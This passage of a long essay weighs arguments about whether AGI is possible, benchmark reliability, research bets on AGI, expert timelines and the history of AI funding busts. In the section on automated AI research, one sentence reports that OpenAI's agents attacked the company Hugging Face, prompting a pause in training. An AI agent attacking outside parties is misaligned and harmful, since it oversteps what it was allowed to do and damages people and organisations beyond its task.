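These results count against the argument that a program can use only the objects, properties and goals its designers defined. Nobody told Astra what the objects in a game did or how to win. In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote a navigation program for one maze game, added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. This is a simple form of working out what the problem is.

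But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which makes them small worlds in Jaeger's sense. ARC Prize itself stresses that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A program that succeeds at them can discover an unstated problem when a definite one exists, but it may still be unable to find a new use for an engine block, where nobody has fixed the range of possible actions and goals.

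### What high scores can hide

Landgrebe and Smith's October 2026 paper gives good reasons to distrust some benchmarks, though it does not discuss the Erdős problems or ARC-AGI-3. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real faults in open-source software and pass the software's own tests. Leading models scored near 80 per cent. OpenAI then audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and in February 2026 reported serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a sign of contamination (test material in the training data). OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

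Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the benchmark overstated what models could do. The audit only partly supports this. Memorised solutions raise a score, but tests that reject correct work lower it, and the audit's figures do not show which effect was larger. Landgrebe and Smith also mention SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code to limit contamination. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it at its release, compared with over 70 per cent for similar models on the older benchmark. Its tasks were also longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so contamination explains an unknown share of the gap.

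Contamination is difficult to rule out. In one experiment, commercial models could guess incorrect answer options that testers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which suggests the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in every setting.

Selective reporting can also inflate scores. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten equally good versions each receive a rating with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith connect these problems to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

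Sceptics can also point to ARC Prize's own list. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.8 per cent on the new ARC-AGI-3. Even if a better harness had tripled that last score, the model's success on the older tests would have carried over poorly to the new games, which ordinary people could solve. Later models did far better, but by then developers had had months to practise on the public games. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from practice and how much from a more general improvement.

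#### Reliability

A single success is also weak evidence of how often a model will succeed. Counting the official run, Astra solved one Erdős problem in all six attempts, but solved two others in only one of three attempts each. OpenAI reported in November that its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was correct on all five attempts for 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). One task was to calculate California's spending on medical transport from official expenditure reports.

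If all the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, this would mean a success rate of about 91 per cent per attempt, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. A job that depended on ten such answers would be entirely right only about 39 per cent of the time. Human analysts also make mistakes, so a fair judgement would need their results on the same questions.

This weakness is less visible in mathematics than in most work because Lean rejects wrong proofs automatically. A failed attempt costs money but does no other harm. No program can check a financial forecast or a medical decision in the same way, so people have to find the errors. Landgrebe and Smith similarly blame AI-generated code for high maintenance costs and some outages, but they add that LLMs are very effective for programming when people review the output carefully.

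### Whether AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, months before Astra's release, *Nature* published a commentary by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, which argued that AGI already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case and prints replies from readers, many of them philosophers.

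Chen and his co-authors informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do. People judge one another's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, without examining each other's brains. They argue that if the same standard applies to machines, current LLMs provide more evidence of general intelligence than people usually ask of a human.

Daniel Story objects that Chen and his co-authors apply their definition of AGI inconsistently. The definition takes humans as its standard, and some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, yet they dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. They point out that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Story replies that the alien might be intelligent without meeting their definition of AGI. He is right about the definition, though they could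 repair it by limiting it to tasks that need no body.

Will Conner thinks general intelligence may require forming new goals and pursuing them adaptively. Chen and his co-authors concede that LLMs do not do this as humans do, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while only answering questions. This reply works for their own definition of general intelligence, but not for the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy.

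The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that behaviour alone does not establish intelligence, because a table listing a good reply to every possible input would pass any typed test without being intelligent. He concludes that it matters how a system produces its answers, and that people may reasonably infer more from a human's answer than from a computer's. This is sound as a point about the meaning of "intelligence". But whoever filled in the table would need the answers first, and nobody had a disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture to put in it. Stored answers therefore cannot explain Astra's success, though this does not show that Astra thinks as people do.

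The dispute resumed when Astra came out. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". He had an interest in saying so, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use. OpenAI did not make that claim, according to *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an AI engineer in Entrepreneur. The piece cites the business professor Ethan Mollick's phrase "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, disputed that Astra is AGI, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra a "meaningful step change" in a quotation that OpenAI published at the launch. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI.

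More test results will not settle this dispute as long as people mean different things by AGI. Systems as good as Astra at mathematics and puzzles may satisfy Chen's definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of paid work, which neither the Erdős problems nor ARC-AGI-3 measures.

### Which results would change the argument

If a machine does something, then machines can do it in practice and therefore in principle. Astra's proofs thus refute the claim that no algorithm can solve a previously unsolved problem, whatever argument is given for that claim. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

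Other claims in principle survive because these tests do not measure what those claims are about. Searle granted that a program might answer perfectly but denied that it would understand. Lucas's argument compares what a person could prove with what one particular machine could prove, so no list of theorems proved by machines can refute it. Landgrebe and Smith's main claim concerns the full range of human behaviour in an open environment. A machine that worked for years in varied jobs, among people and without special preparation, would refute it, but a perfect score in a set of games would not.

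Failures are weaker evidence, because they mainly reflect the limits of present methods. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that it would be a mistake to take the failure of benchmarks as support for their impossibility thesis.

Several results would count against the view that present methods will reach AGI. A model could solve only those Erdős problems whose solutions were public before its training ended. Epoch can check for this by removing those problems and comparing models on the rest. Models could score near zero on each new kind of test until developers had practised on it, while untrained people kept succeeding at the first attempt. The share of questions that models answer correctly five times out of five could stop rising even as companies spent more. Or progress could stay concentrated in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answers, and remain slow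 in work where people have to judge them.

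## The research bets on general intelligence and what each assumes

Companies are spending large sums because they expect today's methods, or others they hope to invent, to lead to AGI. Each research programme is a bet on premises that could be false, and the impossibility arguments apply more strongly to some programmes than to others.

### Scaling language models

The largest bet is on scaling, which means improving LLMs by giving them more computing power, data and parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Developers combine it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Fortune (2025) reported that hundreds of billions of dollars were going into computing hardware and energy, and that predictions of early AGI help to justify the spending. Only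 part of this spending is a bet on AGI, because the same data centres run products that customers already pay for.

Scaling attracts money partly because some of its effects are predictable. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their errors in predicting text:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is error that remains however large the model gets. Halving the second term takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much data. Since the computation grows roughly as N × D, halving both takes about 90 times as much computation. The formula does not give the value of L, if there is one, at which a model becomes generally intelligent.

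This bet assumes that LLMs will keep gaining abilities for as long as companies can afford the next step, and that what they learn from tasks with checkable answers will carry over to work that only people can judge. Under van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, the bet would fail if someone showed that human behaviour itself is hard to learn, which nobody has done. An early sign of failure would be a series of models, each costing far more than the last, whose prediction error kept falling while their performance at hard-to-check work stayed the same.

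The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who contributed to the association's study, said that the vast investments in scaling, without comparable efforts to understand what was going on, "always seemed to me to be misplaced", according to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*.

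The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. Of these, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about 20 per cent were students. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76 per cent is probably a share of fewer than 475 people. The survey also predates the results of 2026, and people in early 2025 may have taken "current approaches" to mean something narrower than the mixture of scaling and reinforcement learning that companies use now.

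A more recent poll found less doubt. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, says that 52.4 per cent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 per cent thought they might be. The two surveys asked different questions of different small samples, so the difference between their results is only weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

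### Using AI to do AI research

OpenAI is also betting that its models can take over much of the work of improving models. It aims to build an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has already reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

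OpenAI has not published a budget for this, but its usage figures indicate the scale. In mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The agents succeeded more often than in January, though OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and calls its measurements preliminary.

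The bet assumes that the work agents can do is the bottleneck in research. If agents make four fifths of a project ten times as fast and leave the rest unchanged, the project takes 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 of its former time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would only make it five times as fast, because the last fifth would still take as long as before. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become important bottlenecks, and says the supply of computing power may also matter more over time.

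If the arguments that no algorithm can be creative or choose worthwhile problems were sound, they would defeat this bet more directly than any other. According to OpenAI's own figures, high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of what the agents write, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If these figures stayed the same for another year while the number of experiments kept rising, the agents would be speeding up routine work without replacing the researcher.

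People might also stop the work on purpose. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

### World models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that scaling up LLMs alone would not lead to human-level AI, as Fortune reported. He has since left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs, which announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion. The company is working on world models, systems that predict how a situation will change, including in response to their own actions.

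In LeCun's method, one neural network turns each piece of a video into a list of numbers, and another predicts the list for a missing piece from the lists for the rest. The method doesn't predict every pixel of the next frame because most details, such as the movement of leaves, are unpredictable and unimportant. To act, the system simulates sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted result comes closest to the goal. In 2025 Meta trained a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. A robot arm using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new settings 65 to 80 per cent of the time.

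This bet assumes the physical world is regular enough for a machine to learn it mostly by watching. The AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI counters that passively viewing video does not teach an agent how to act. V-JEPA 2 is consistent with this objection, because it needed recordings of a robot's actions before it could control one, though it needed surprisingly few.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument applies directly to this project, since they deny that anyone can adequately model an open environment. Roli and colleagues' argument about unlisted uses for things also threatens it, though a system that predicts the results of its actions has a means of finding such uses. The bet would look doubtful if every new home, tool or kind of object still required new robot recordings, or if predictions beyond a few seconds remained too poor to plan with.

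### Learning from less data

Meta's largest Llama 3 model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need more than a million years to hear that much. Children also see, touch and act, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped, but the gap suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. In an interview that November he said that today's models generalise far worse than people and that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. His company has no product and has not published its method. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work at DeepMind, has founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised about $1.1 billion in 2026 for systems that learn from their own experience instead of from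 human text. The AAAI panel identified similar gaps in 2025. According to The Decoder, it found that current systems could not learn continuously and could not remember particular events as people do.

The backers of this bet assume that a better learning method exists and that a fairly small team can find it. Children are good evidence that such a method exists. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule it out, so the most relevant objection is practical, that engineers may need too long to find the right inductive biases.

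Outsiders will find it hard to tell if this bet is failing, because a company that publishes nothing does not report its dead ends. One useful sign would be that its models, trained on, say, a hundredth of the data, still cannot match an ordinary LLM on an independent test. Another would be that the company quietly starts selling conventional LLMs.

### Neural networks with symbolic reasoning

Some researchers want to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules and can guarantee their conclusions. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), for example, a symbolic program derives everything it can from the facts of a geometry problem. If it gets stuck, a language model suggests an extra point or line to draw, and the program tries again. The system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

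Google has not published how much it spends on hybrids. Harmonic, whose system writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, had raised about $295 million by late 2025. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, co-founded Ndea to build systems in which neural networks guide a search for short programs.

Researchers have favoured this approach more than its funding suggests. Of the AAAI respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 per cent estimated that human-level reasoning would need at least 50 per cent symbolic methods, and 24.8 per cent put the share at 75 per cent or more. It is unclear what these percentages measure. For example, Astra, a neural network, wrote a symbolic program to get through a maze, and nobody can say what percentage of that system was symbolic.

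A hybrid works only if the network can reliably express the important parts of a problem in symbols. Cyc's history is a warning against relying on people to write the symbols, but it has little bearing on symbols that a network learns to write. Denning's argument from tacit knowledge would defeat the bet only if the neural part could not capture the knowledge that the symbols leave out. Hybrids have so far done best in mathematics and programming, where formal languages already existed. If they continue to add little in fields such as law or nursing, that will suggest that the symbolic half does not extend to most human work.

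### New hardware and simulated brains

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large AI data centre uses hundreds of megawatts. This difference has encouraged companies to build chips that work more like neurons or that compute directly with continuous physical quantities. Intel's Hala Point system (2024) has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, and Unconventional AI raised $475 million in late 2025 for energy-efficient hardware unlike standard digital chips.

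Such hardware could make every other bet cheaper. It would not help if the brain did something uncomputable, unless the hardware used the same physics. Betting on the hardware alone to reach AGI assumes that cost is the main obstacle, and that bet would fail if cheaper computing only produced more of the same mistakes.

Researchers could simulate a whole human brain without first understanding intelligence, but they would have to know which details to copy and be able to measure them. The European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. The project produced brain atlases and software, but no simulated human brain. Landgrebe and Smith's objection about measurement applies to this bet more than to any other. Simulations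 of small brains, such as the fly's, offer an early test. If adding known biology stopped improving their predictions, the approach would look doubtful.

One very small bet is on living cells. In 2022 researchers led by the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 neurons in a dish had got better at a simple version of the video game Pong. The company raised about $10 million the following year. The result is a long way from general intelligence, but some of the arguments that no program can be generally intelligent, including Jaeger's, would not apply to a machine made of neurons.

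### The assumption the bets share

All of these projects except the living neurons assume that intelligence is computable. LLMs, world models and symbolic programs run on digital computers, and a digital computer could simulate the new chips as accurately as the task requires. Spreading money across these methods therefore doesn't protect investors if that assumption is wrong.

To use invented numbers, suppose that five separate bets each have a 30 per cent chance of success if intelligence is computable and none if it is not. If it is computable, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that it is computable should therefore put the overall chance at about 75 per cent. Five more bets of the same kind would raise this to about 87 per cent, but adding more could never raise it above 90 per cent.

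The research bets on general intelligence depend on one another. The automated researcher is an LLM, so it will be only as good as scaling makes it. World models and probably most of the new learning methods also use deep neural networks, which have many layers of units between input and output. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2025) argues that such networks are poor candidates for AGI because of their many limitations. If that is right, LeCun's world-model project is as much at risk of failing as the LLMs he criticises.

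Funding is also very uneven. The companies above that pursue alternatives to scaling have raised about $6 billion over several years, at most a few per cent of the hundreds of billions going into computing hardware.

It is still reasonable to assume that general intelligence is computable, because no well-tested theory allows brains to do anything uncomputable. Few researchers seem to doubt it. Only 3.9 per cent of the Cybernews respondents, or four people, thought AGI could not be built, and the AAAI chapter on embodied AI reports no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots so far. Agreement among people who work on AI is weak evidence, since those who think the goal is impossible are less likely to join the field. But an investor has more reason to worry that the chosen method will be wrong, late or too expensive than that no method exists.

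### When researchers expect AGI

How long a bet takes matters to the people paying for it. The largest survey on this question is by AI Impacts, which has questioned AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the fourth round, AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 replies remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

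AI Impacts asked researchers for the year by which there was a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2042, compared with 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. But when asked when every occupation could be automated, they answered 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. At least one of the dates must be a poor guide to what researchers expect.

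AI Impacts also thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys of AI researchers may attract optimists, and that even AI experts have no track record of predicting AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Its April and May 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of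 the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2039 from 25 to about 20 per cent (0.8 × 25), and moves the date by which AGI is more likely than not to about 2057. These figures are rough because medians from different questions do not combine exactly.

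The panel may be too cautious about the near future. It also forecast the longest software task that the best AI model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert's answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, which makes these measurements, had already recorded 3 hours and 6 minutes.

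The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, was a bigger surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4 per cent a year, yet the computer-checked proof that Claude helped to produce arrived about a year after the forecast. Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check the answers.

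Heads of AI companies have made much bolder forecasts than the vast majority of the panel. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, said that AGI could come as early as 2026. Company heads know more about unreleased models, but they also gain from high expectations. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them had moved their dates earlier and that none was especially reliable.

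In late 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether AGI already existed. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3 per cent said that it did, while 19.4 per cent said that current methods were enough to reach it. At least three respondents therefore said that AGI existed without also saying that current methods were enough to reach it.

### Whether AGI should be the goal

Confusion of this kind is one reason some researchers want the field to give up AGI as its main goal, whether or not anyone can build it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the shared word hides disagreement about what people are trying to build. It cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's charter defines AGI very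 differently.

They think that a vague goal also leads to bad science, because researchers can interpret almost any result as progress and no experiment can refute that claim. A vague goal lets developers put off deciding what a system is for, and so how to test it. It also favours projects that need enormous computing power, which leaves the choice of goals to a few companies and excludes most universities, other disciplines and the people whom the systems affect. They recommend instead that more people help choose many specific goals, and that computing power be divided more evenly among those goals.

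One reply is to keep the goal and define it better. Majumdar's proposal to specify the tasks and how to score them would remove much of the vagueness. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the problems. They argue that a single unifying goal conflicts with their recommendation of many specific ones, but this will not persuade anyone who rejects the recommendation. They also argue that the words "intelligence" and "general" raise such high expectations that even careful definitions will feed hype. That is an empirical claim, and the posts declaring AGI's arrival when Astra came out support it.

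Scientific results support both specialised and general AI. The AAAI panel cites AlphaFold, a specialised DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of what AI can do for science without being general. But a general-purpose model settled Erdős's 1931 question. A specialised system might have settled it for less, although nobody had built one.

According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, when AAAI respondents were asked to choose, 77 per cent prioritised AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent prioritised pursuing AGI directly. The choice is somewhat artificial, since a person could want AGI and also want its risks to be acceptable.

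The best argument for spreading effort more widely is the field's history. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that researchers neglected deep neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, while the AI industry invested in expert systems. The market for expert systems then collapsed, and neural networks became the basis of most of what the industry now sells.

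## How the two earlier busts happened

Denning and Lewis date the two busts to the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, when sponsors cut their funding for AI. The sponsors had paid for specific things, such as readable translations or a self-driving vehicle, and they mostly stopped when the results fell short or something cheaper did the job. Politics also played a part. Nobody had proved in either period that general intelligence was impossible. Historians disagree about whether the first bust was a general one.

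### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a small set of chosen Russian sentences, including one about making TNT from coal. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science and hoped computers would soon translate any Russian technical paper into English as good as an American scientist's.

By October 1963 the three agencies paying for most of this work, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, wanted outside advice. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), put the agencies' spending over about a decade at $19.8 million, including $11.9 million from the Department of Defense. Hutchins (1996), in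 *ALPAC*, estimates that American machine translation research actually received about $12–13 million. The larger total includes computer equipment, linguistic research largely unrelated to translation, and $59,000 for the committee itself.

The committee relied partly on reading tests. People who read uncorrected machine translations of Russian physics were 21 per cent slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. After human editors had corrected the output, comprehension was still 13 per cent lower. In the earth sciences, editing reduced the gap in comprehension only from 25 to 23 per cent.

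The committee printed samples that show why. The Russian word for an onion also means a bow, and one program put "onion/bow" in a list of plants and left the choice to the reader. Another translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". To choose correctly between "onion" and "bow", a program would have to know that an onion is a plant and a bow is not. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, called this a semantic barrier and thought adequate translation would have to wait until machines could understand the text.

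Machine translation also cost more than human translation. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, not counting overheads, and more than 70 per cent of that went on correcting the text and laying it out again. Freelance translators working for a government service cost other agencies $16 per 1,000 English words, overheads included. Russian text usually gets longer in English, so the real gap was probably somewhat smaller. Machine translation was also slower. The Air Force took 109 days on average, while the service promised 50 pages in 15 days. The service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 a month, so there was no shortage of translators for machines to fill.

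The committee thought a quick success "very unlikely", but it did not call machine translation impossible, and it quoted Yngve's conviction that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. It recommended supporting research on language for its own sake, and Pierce suggested $2.5–3 million a year for this.

Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that sponsors had been cutting their support for machine translation for four or five years. Georgetown, the best-known project, received nothing after 1963. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, jumped to about $2 million in 1964, then fell to $680,000. The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected* instead describes an abrupt end to funding, after which the NSF gave the subject no attention until 1985. Hutchins says the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years,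 but adds that projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

He also faults the committee for considering only the American government's need to read Russian. Other people had different needs, and research continued in Europe and Japan. Even in the United States, 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory regularly used uncorrected machine translations and were satisfied with them, mainly because they arrived quickly. Georgetown's director told Nelson that freely usable machine translation was four to five years away, but the forecast was wrong by decades.

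### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Researchers in the rest of AI were making larger promises. In 1960 Simon forecast that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, quotes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) as an example of how consistently the field's founders overestimated their methods. As late as 1972, scientists wrote to the British mathematician James Lighthill that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000.

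Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, while researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an expensive American computer. The council published his survey with replies from researchers as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain and nervous system, and work on robots that was supposed to connect the two. He found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and brain studies, and much less in robotics. He compared automation research with what ordinary engineers had achieved in the same years. Regulators, for example, had accepted that an aircraft landing system built with conventional methods would fail less than once in ten million landings. His most notorious example of failure was machine translation, for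 which he cited the American committee's findings.

He blamed many of the disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the extremely rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets bigger. If a robot can choose among 10 actions at each step, there are 10¹² possible 12-step plans. A computer checking a billion plans a second could check them all in about 17 minutes, but checking every 20-step plan would take it more than 3,000 years. A computer ten times as fast could plan only one step further in the same time, so waiting for better hardware would not help much.

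Programs could avoid the explosion by using rules of thumb, such as an estimate of how close each position is to the goal. Lighthill objected that people had to supply these estimates, so the program relied on human intelligence. He concluded that the successful programs each contained a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject, and that hopes for a general method had not been met.

This was a fair description of AI in 1972. It doesn't prove a permanent limit on machines, because people don't always have to supply the knowledge. AlphaZero, for example, later learned to evaluate chess positions itself.

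Lighthill's independence is doubtful. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council steered him before he began, and the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's concerns about cost. Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. This doesn't refute Lighthill's argument about combinations, but it makes the report weaker evidence that an impartial judge had found AI inadequate.

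According to the overview in the online edition of the report, the British academic establishment, including the council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The next major British effort grew out of a meeting in September 1982.

### Whether there was a first winter

American funding changed at about the same time, partly for political reasons. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, without requiring specific results. During the Vietnam War, Congress worried about the military's power over universities, and in 1973 it barred the agency from funding work that was not directly related to military needs. The agency, renamed DARPA with a D for Defense, attached more conditions to its grants.

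Some projects lost funding even after meeting their targets. From 1971 to 1976, DARPA spent about $15 million on programs that could understand speech. One of them, Harpy, met the goal of handling about 1,000 words with few errors, but only for sentences that followed a fixed grammar. DARPA did not fund a second five years because it wanted something military personnel could use, and Harpy was still far from that.

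Haigh denies that these events amount to a winter. The main society for AI researchers in those years, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. References to artificial intelligence in books also rose steadily through the 1970s.

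Membership measures interest, and a field can gain students while its best-funded laboratories lose money. Haigh accepts that the few elite sites may have suffered, and points out that their researchers gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs that shaped later accounts of the field. The cuts to machine translation and British AI were real, but there is little evidence that the whole field shrank.

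### Expert systems

Some researchers built a product from the narrow knowledge Lighthill had complained about. He had praised Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Edward Feigenbaum, who had led its development at Stanford, argued that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could perform as well as a highly skilled professional. Programs built on this idea were called expert systems. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, wrote down rules of the form "if this is true, do that", and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that had led to it and asked the expert how to correct them.

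The standard success story was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON worked out a complete set that would fit together. Its first version had 480 rules. American Scientist puts its savings at $25 million a year by 1986. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that DEC claimed more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system. Both figures are company estimates, not independent measurements.

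New companies sold expert-system software, consulting and special computers. Peter Hart, who founded one of them, recalled that a new company seemed to appear every week.

### Japan's project and the American response

Governments added money because they feared Japanese competition. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began its ten-year Fifth Generation project to build computers that would reason by logic and converse in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned for a comparable American effort, warning that Japan would otherwise take over computing as it had taken over television sets and motorcycles.

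In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion on computer research over ten years. Britain started the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million in public and private money, though only part of it went to AI. DARPA promised Congress direct military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. According to Haigh, DARPA's plan was based on the assumption that existing methods for vision, language and expert reasoning were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware. Lighthill had warned against that assumption in his argument about combinations.

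Some AI researchers saw the danger. At the field's 1984 conference in the United States, the Yale professor Drew McDermott (not XCON's designer) described a worst case in which the vehicles, the Japanese project and every start-up failed within five years, and researchers renamed their projects to get funding. He said some people called this an "AI Winter".

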